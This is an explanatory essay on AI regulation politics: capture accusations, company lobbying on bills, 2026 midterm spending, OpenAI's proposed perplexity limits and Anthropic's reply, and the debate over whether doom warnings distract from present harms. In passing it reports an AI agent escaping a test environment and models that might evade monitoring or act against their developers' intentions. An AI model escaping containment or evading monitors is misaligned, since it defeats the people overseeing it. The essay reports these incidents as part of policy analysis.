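A rule can favour large companies even when its supporters are sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "Baptists and bootleggers", after American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close. Andreessen applied the pattern to AI in his 2023 essay on why AI will save the world. His Baptists are people who truly believe AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation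 protected them from competitors. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, likewise told TheWrap that AI doomers might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

Yandle's pattern explains how a rule gets political support, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. A ban on Sunday liquor sales that enriched bootleggers might still have reduced drunkenness. The pattern also fits campaigns against regulation. Many accelerationists sincerely believe that rules will delay cures for diseases, and investors who would save money without the rules support the same campaigns.

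### The same accusation from opposite camps

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

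Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation in a statement a week later, and that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

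Most of the accusers had interests too. Sacks and Ng invested in startups. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away, when he accused the pause campaigner Max Tegmark in 2023 of risking "catastrophe" by holding AI back. Having an interest doesn't make either the accusers or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

The AI Now Institute is just as suspicious of the companies but expects them to want something different from the government. It thinks talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI harms their citizens. It says both the Biden and Trump administrations have helped American AI companies through investment, executive power and a lack of regulation. It also blames warnings of existential risk for increasingly aggressive export controls.

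The two camps want opposite remedies. Ng called licensing for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea", and Andreessen wants startups and open-source developers to be free to compete without regulatory protection for anyone. Critics on the left, such as Gebru and Bender, want more regulation, as long as the industry doesn't write it.

The camps also make different predictions. Large companies should campaign for strict rules that cover their smaller competitors if Sacks and Ng are right, but for weak rules or none if AI Now is. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have borrowed versions of an argument that critics on the left made popular, so readers can easily lose track of which prediction a speaker is making.

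### What the companies did about each bill

The best single piece of evidence for Ng's version is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2023. He said that AI could cause significant harm to the world and proposed a new agency to license the most capable systems. But Time reported the following month that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the company had told European officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be disastrous.

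The table gives the companies' positions on five measures. SB 1047 and SB 53 were bills in California, and the RAISE Act was a bill in New York.

| Measure | Whom it covered | What companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | All developers of such models, with extra duties for the most powerful | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties; the European startups Mistral and Aleph Alpha sought to keep such models out of the Act | Law since 2024 |
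| SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; Elon Musk supported it | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | State governments | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
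| SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic endorsed it; Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the most expensive models | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final, softer version; investors in OpenAI helped fund a campaign against its co-author | The governor signed it in December 2025 |

This record is hard to reconcile with Ng's version. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers who could spend $100 million on training a model, so most startups would have been exempt and the costs would have fallen on the largest companies. Three of those companies opposed it. The Obsolete Newsletter concluded that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever its leaders have said in public. Startup investors also fought the bill, arguing that it would discourage large companies from releasing open models for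 startups to build on. A rule can hurt small companies in this way even if they are exempt from it, but the large companies still didn't want this one.

The European debate over rules on general-purpose models only partly fits the theory. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were small compared with OpenAI, resisted the rules, as expected if compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. But the theory also predicts that the large American companies would welcome the rules, and they lobbied for lighter ones instead.

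Anthropic fits this claim better, since it warned loudly and then supported SB 53. A company can gain from a rule that exempts small firms if complying costs its large rivals more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic had published one in 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published such plans before the bill passed, so Anthropic could not have gained much advantage over them. Clark also complained publicly in June 2025 that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies, which counts against the idea that he wanted to hurt them.

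AI Now's version fits the table better, because large companies mostly tried to weaken or prevent binding rules. It is also closer to what specialists feared. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control of information that governments need. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record what experts believed and do not measure how often these methods worked.

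Companies can also shape a law after it passes. The EU's code of practice explains what the AI Act requires of general-purpose models. In 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that the developers of these models had attended special workshops with the people drafting the code, while most other participants had much less access. Some contact of this kind is unavoidable, because the developers know most about their own models, but it still gives them an advantage over a consumer group that wants a stricter code.

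The argument for federal pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws) relies on the same premise as the capture theory, that fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. If each of fifty states has its own AI law, a startup may have to pay a fixed cost fifty times. A single national rule could therefore help small companies, provided that it contains real requirements. The ban the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws and put no national safety law in their place.

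Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would make only the leading AI companies submit to outside audits. A company that wanted to burden startups would prefer a bill that covered startups too.

But a company gives up little by supporting an audit that nobody knows how to carry out. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology examined what the framework would need in order to work. The framework's most important requirements, such as third-party audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Governments also lack certified assessors and agreed ways to measure loss of control. This may only mean that regulation has to start before the science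 is finished. Until it is finished, though, officials will depend on the companies to tell them what a good test looks like, which is the kind of influence that nine of Wei's experts mentioned.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan described the network's aims as blocking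 state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the network's priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from campaign finance records that Amodei gave the network $1 million.

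Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit tied to those super PACs, on condition that none of it be used to influence an election, according to Anthropic (2026). The condition restricts the group less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. At most a quarter of that had come from Anthropic, which had not yet made its July donation.

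The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, but they became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance observers thought the networks had realised how much voters disliked AI. The cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*.

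The spending achieved little. Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

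OpenAI's president and investors paid to defeat one of the few legislators who had written a safety law, whereas Ng's version of the charge predicts that they would fund candidates who wanted strict licensing. Anthropic's donations fit Sacks's accusation more easily. Axios (2026) reported that the company gave the second $20 million because of the growing power and risks of AI models, including its own. At least one of Public First's priorities, controls on chip exports, would also help Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese companies to compete, so a company can evidently believe in a rule and also profit from it.

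### The limits proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

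The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers often report its logarithm, called pretraining loss. Under a limit, companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough.

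Regulatory capture in its usual form would produce a rule that is expensive for small companies. This limit would mainly bind the leaders. A startup years away from reaching it could ignore it, and slower rivals could catch up while the leaders waited, so it would be a poor way to keep competitors out.

The proposal looks more like a cartel, in which rivals agree to compete less. AI companies spend heavily to stay ahead of one another, and all of them could save money if they agreed to slow down together. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, described the largest companies' plans for cooperation as "a cartel by another name" in September, after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Amodei had asked the US government to help the companies cooperate, for example by granting waivers from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that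 when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off".

The request for a waiver doesn't show whether Gomez is right. According to Yildirim, some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output, so companies that sincerely wanted to pause together might need the government's permission. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need a waiver, because airlines already share safety information under existing law. But the November proposal asks for an agreement not to build a product, which is much more restrictive than sharing information about accidents.

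The missing details would be more informative than the waiver. Companies that fear superintelligence should want an early limit, outside inspectors and penalties for cheating. A cartel would also need a way to catch cheats, since each member would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. A proposal without enforcement is most useful to a company that wants credit for restraint without having to practise it, although it could also be an honest opening offer. Brockman's donations make the less generous reading easier to believe, because he helped pay for a campaign against state laws that carry penalties before proposing limits that so far have no penalties.

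OpenAI has made some sacrifices. It published its own perplexity figures, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this a real sacrifice. The company also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than the proposal, but a company that fears lawsuits might also stop testing a model that keeps escaping.

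Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures, but he identified three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes them:

- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.
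- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and this would cost almost nothing.
- Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Some numbers support the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open models with the same perplexity and found that their abilities still grew about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the result would apply to those models, especially once companies had a reason to focus on other methods.

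A company looking for an advantage could have accepted OpenAI's measure and kept improving its models through reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic has thousands of training environments. Kaplan instead wants companies to track the abilities of fully trained models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Limits based on those measures would restrict Anthropic's own work, and he admitted that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents. His reply is therefore modest evidence that he is sincere. It also gives the companies more to negotiate before anyone has to stop, and long negotiations do little harm to a company that expects to stay ahead.

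Comparing the first limit with the companies' training plans would help show whether these proposals are sincere. The companies would give up nothing by agreeing to a limit beyond anything they intend to build in the next year, but they would give up a great deal if the limit stopped a model that OpenAI or Anthropic is already training and outsiders could check compliance.

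## The claim that doom warnings distract from present harms

Six days after Coxon resigned, The Intercept published Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). By then Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower AI development. Lennard found the timing suspicious because Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some wanted AI out of classrooms. Whatever the executives believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

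The timing of the warnings is weak evidence that they were meant to distract. Wright (2026) noted in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* that technology executives had been making such predictions for years, and Lennard agrees that the talk is old. Executives could still have repeated an old belief because the moment was convenient, but Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins also explain why they spoke in September. Any attempt to distract voters from data centres failed, as the November ballot measures showed.

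Critics who call doom warnings a distraction may mean any of three things:

- The public worries less about present harms.
- Lawmakers, journalists and funders do less about them.
- Companies escape blame for them.

In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter steered discussion towards imaginary machines and that accountability belongs with the people who build real ones. Gebru has since emphasized accountability more. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders market "superintelligent" systems instead of discussing faulty ones, and lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

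Other critics are more concerned about institutions. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) argues that the press is so obsessed with doomsday that it overlooks the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes distraction as a deliberate industry strategy. People in the industry have made the complaint too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved everyone's full attention.

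### What the complaint assumes

Doom warnings are a harmful distraction from present harms only if attention is scarce, the two concerns compete for it, and the distant danger gets more of it than it deserves.

Attention is scarce in some places, such as Senate subcommittee hearings and newspaper front pages, but it is less clear that the concerns compete. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, could cover both a biased hiring system and an agent that escapes from a test.

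In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct the argument as the claim that doom talk distracts from present harms in four ways: by increasing hype and investment, by letting executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, by helping companies turn discussion towards the future, and by leading politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. They ask whether each effect exists, whether doom talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

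Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of the argument that doom warnings distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that concerns about present harms and extinction sometimes lead to different priorities. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may think useless.

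They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than saying they are false. One of the seven also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to look for evidence elsewhere as well.

Whether the distant danger deserves less attention depends on how likely it is. If Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, a pause advocate could equally call a copyright hearing a distraction from the risk of extinction. The complaint that doom warnings distract from present harms is therefore not a reason to think extinction unlikely, because people who make it have usually already decided that it is.

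Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes an argument that depends less on probability. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter yet. This is a fair rebuke to people who ignored AI's harms until they were at risk themselves. But extinction would also kill the people Whittaker is defending, so her argument supports attending to present harms but doesn't justify ignoring warnings about extinction.

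### Three experiments on public concern

The claim about public worry is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

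The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its present harms and another about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

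Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

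The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some positive results by chance, so the last column shows whether each effect was still statistically significant after correcting for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
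|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
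| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, led them to see AI as more capable of causing present harms. The only result that suggests distraction comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The larger third study did not replicate this, and its results are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points but hardly with one of 0.4. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

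This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people worry less about other risks. But participants who rated the risks did not have to choose between them. They could give extinction an 8 and job losses a 9, whereas an editor who runs one story on the front page has to leave another off. The researchers also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's test relies on the ratings. The test measures what people thought just after reading five headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect. A senator could also remain as worried about biased software as before and still spend the year's hearings on superintelligence.

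*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly considers the experiments evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

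### What journalists and lawmakers paid attention to

If doom talk had crowded present harms out of the news, extinction should take up much of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects. The articles came from 27 countries and dated from January 2022 to October 2024, and each could belong to several categories.

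| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, so small differences mean little, but errors on that scale can't explain the gap between 7% and 51%. Critics have a better case on the environment, which got about a quarter as much coverage as extinction. Right-leaning outlets devoted 9.1% of their articles to existential risks and 0.7% to environmental ones, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% at left-leaning outlets. But right-leaning outlets may have cared little about the environment to begin with, so the figures don't show that one subject displaced the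 other.

Changes in coverage over time are more informative. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, found that articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones, though most articles did not argue mainly about risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" became more common. Such references could distract readers from present harms, because someone who hears only that AI is dangerous doesn't learn which company harmed whom, or how. Counting the topics of articles would miss this effect.

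In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) argues that optimism, rather than warnings of doom, was mostly what pushed present harms aside in the US Senate. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it. Altman told senators that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, though current ones could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.

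Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. In Leach's reading, the belief that nobody can stop AI kept senators from limiting it for any reason, so it worked against pause advocates as much as against AI ethics scholars.

Leach was looking for industry influence and chose passages to illustrate each idea, so her paper does not measure how much time each subject received. Her list of hearings suggests that senators did not ignore present harms. One hearing was about the future of journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, testified at the last hearing on the list.

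State politicians have paid even less attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, but the reports gave significantly less space to severe, unlikely scenarios. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

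Britain is a better example for the critics. In 2023 its government held an AI summit at Bletchley Park that focused on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this as normal for an international meeting, since climate summits also focus on warming rather than local air pollution. But Mulgan calls the summit a prime example of distraction. It launched a public institute to test AI models, and he thinks companies prefer such projects to legislation. He also thinks the projects attract clever people who might otherwise write enforceable rules. He makes the same complaint about the ethics centres that technology companies set up in universities. If Mulgan is right, research on bias can distract lawmakers as much as research on extinction if it doesn't lead to legislation.

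The evidence on funding is limited. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown. But these organisations might have received more without the warnings about extinction, and 2023 was too early to see where most of the new money would go.

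### Vinsel on the critics' own choice of topics

Vinsel thinks scholars who criticise technology also neglect present harms. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, summarised Vinsel's 2024 essay on the subject in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post that the National Education Policy Center republished. In Vinsel's view, progressive academics say they care about suffering, then study whatever the industry is promoting that year, including "barely existing" technologies that have hurt hardly anyone. Work on a new product attracts citations, book contracts and grants.

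Selwyn recognised the habit in his own work. He had been tempted to criticise classroom emotion-reading software, which hardly any schools use. Students and teachers suffer more from bad ordinary software, along with poverty and overwork. He accepts that scholars may be right to look out for future threats, but doubts that their criticism keeps such products out of schools.

Vinsel wants researchers to start with people's pain and then ask what part technology plays in it. His examples, as quoted by Selwyn, include unsafe housing, dirty water and a lack of medicine. He also praises the sociologist Julia Ticona, who met low-paid workers in phone shops and petrol stations and studied how they used their phones to get by. By this standard, a scholar who drops superintelligence to write about the newest chatbot has only moved from one fashionable subject to another. But although researchers who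 always wait until people are suffering can describe the harm very well, they will usually be too late to prevent it.

### Whether Google's warnings shielded it from blame

Google has issued warnings about AI, so its response to criticism can help show whether such warnings let a company escape blame. In 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement and called for an international body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

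"Stochastic Parrots", which Timnit Gebru wrote with colleagues in 2020 while co-leading Google's ethical AI team, was an early and well-documented complaint about a present harm. According to Time, the paper argued that biases in language models resulted from a choice to put speed before safety, and Gebru lost her job after refusing a demand to take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traced the dispute to a last-minute video meeting in which an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru "a jarring command".

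Google treated this criticism badly, but that was more than two years before Hassabis signed the statement. As the critic's employer, Google could act against the critic directly, so it had no need to change the subject to extinction.

In February 2024, after the warnings, Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures of people. Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline for more testing. Swoboda and colleagues see this as a company protecting its brand, which seems right. Google acted quickly on a fault that embarrassed it in front of customers, whereas Gebru's paper had questioned how it built language models. Google's commercial interests explain its responses to both the fault and the paper, and doom warnings don't seem to have played a part in either. But two incidents can't show how companies behave in general, and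 withdrawing a feature is not the same as being liable for it, which is what Gebru says the industry wants to avoid.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements with employees discouraged them from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that OpenAI prefers to restrict talk of every kind of harm. But a company could easily want its chief executive to speak vaguely about humanity's future while its engineers say nothing specific about recent tests, because a vague warning doesn't identify anyone who could sue.

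The warnings may also be making people more suspicious of the industry. Jones writes that the public increasingly distrusts the industry's claims and may conclude that the warnings are meant to hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. If people do conclude this, the warnings have not distracted them from those harms.

### Whether faster AI makes present harms worse

The journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argue that concern about extinction doesn't compete with concern about present harms, because advancing AI makes those harms worse. A better image generator produces more convincing fake nudes, for example, and a company that trains ever larger models needs more electricity and more of other people's writing. If they are right, slowing AI down for fear of extinction also helps the people it is already hurting, and AI ethics scholars have a reason to welcome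 the slowdown even if they think the fear is absurd.

Stopping the development of new models would work best against harms that grow with the technology's power or scale, and some people who warn of doom have campaigned against data centres alongside people focused on present harms. It would work less well against harms that come from weak or badly made systems. A face recognition program that misidentifies Black people more often than white people might improve with further research, although police might then use it more. Stopping development would also do nothing about models already in use. An employer could go on rejecting applicants with biased software it bought years ago, and artists would still not have been paid for the pictures in the training data.

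Piper and Turner's reply therefore gives both groups a reason to support a slowdown, but the laws they want still differ. A government could require the disclosure and accountability that Gebru and her co-authors asked for without slowing AI development, or it could stop all frontier training without requiring either. A lawmaker with time for only one bill would still have to choose between a slowdown and those requirements.

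## Which arguments for pausing and racing need transformative AI to be near

One senator may want to stop data centres being built because they raise household electricity bills, and another because he expects superintelligence by 2028. Both would vote for the same ban, but only the second would lose his reason for supporting it if he learned that transformative AI was fifty years away.

We can sort the arguments for pausing and racing by what they assume about transformative AI. An argument needs transformative AI to be near, which here means within about ten years, if it would no longer support its conclusion were the technology fifty years away. It needs transformative AI only to be possible if it would still work with that delay, but not if nobody could ever build such a system. An argument that would work even then needs neither assumption.

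### Calls for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) depended on the danger being close. It stated that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and its evidence included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the letter's response was "That point is now." If transformative AI were fifty years away, a six-month pause would do little except delay it by six months.

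Other parts of the letter would still apply if transformative AI were far off. It called for watermarks, liability when AI causes harm, and institutions able to handle economic disruption. Gary Marcus signed it, although he considers the extinction scenario absurd, and so did the economist Daron Acemoglu. Signatories could easily have had different reasons for signing, since the first danger the letter listed was machines flooding the public with propaganda.

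Yudkowsky and Soares want far more than a six-month pause, but they refuse to give a date. "We do not pretend to be able to make hard calls", they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

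Their argument therefore needs superintelligence to be possible, but on timing it needs only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out an early arrival. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from MIRI, the research institute where both men work, says that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence within a year. As evidence that experts keep misjudging the pace, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, but in 2033 when asked in 2023. Forecasters with excellent records also gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

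The people in these examples all underestimated the pace of progress. Elon Musk's failed prediction about AI smarter than the smartest human erred in the opposite direction. The Metaculus estimate has also steadied. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2032 in April 2026, so it moved by sixteen years between 2021 and 2023 but by only about one year in the next three. Still, the record supports wide uncertainty, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares need to conclude that "we think humanity should react soon".

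The central claim of their book also depends on timing, though less obviously. As quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, the claim covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". The further off superintelligence is, the more likely engineers are to build it with different techniques. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could therefore accept the claim and still doubt that it will apply.

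The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, contains no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. It begins, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), publicising the statement for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote that leading experts believe superintelligence is "less than ten years away".

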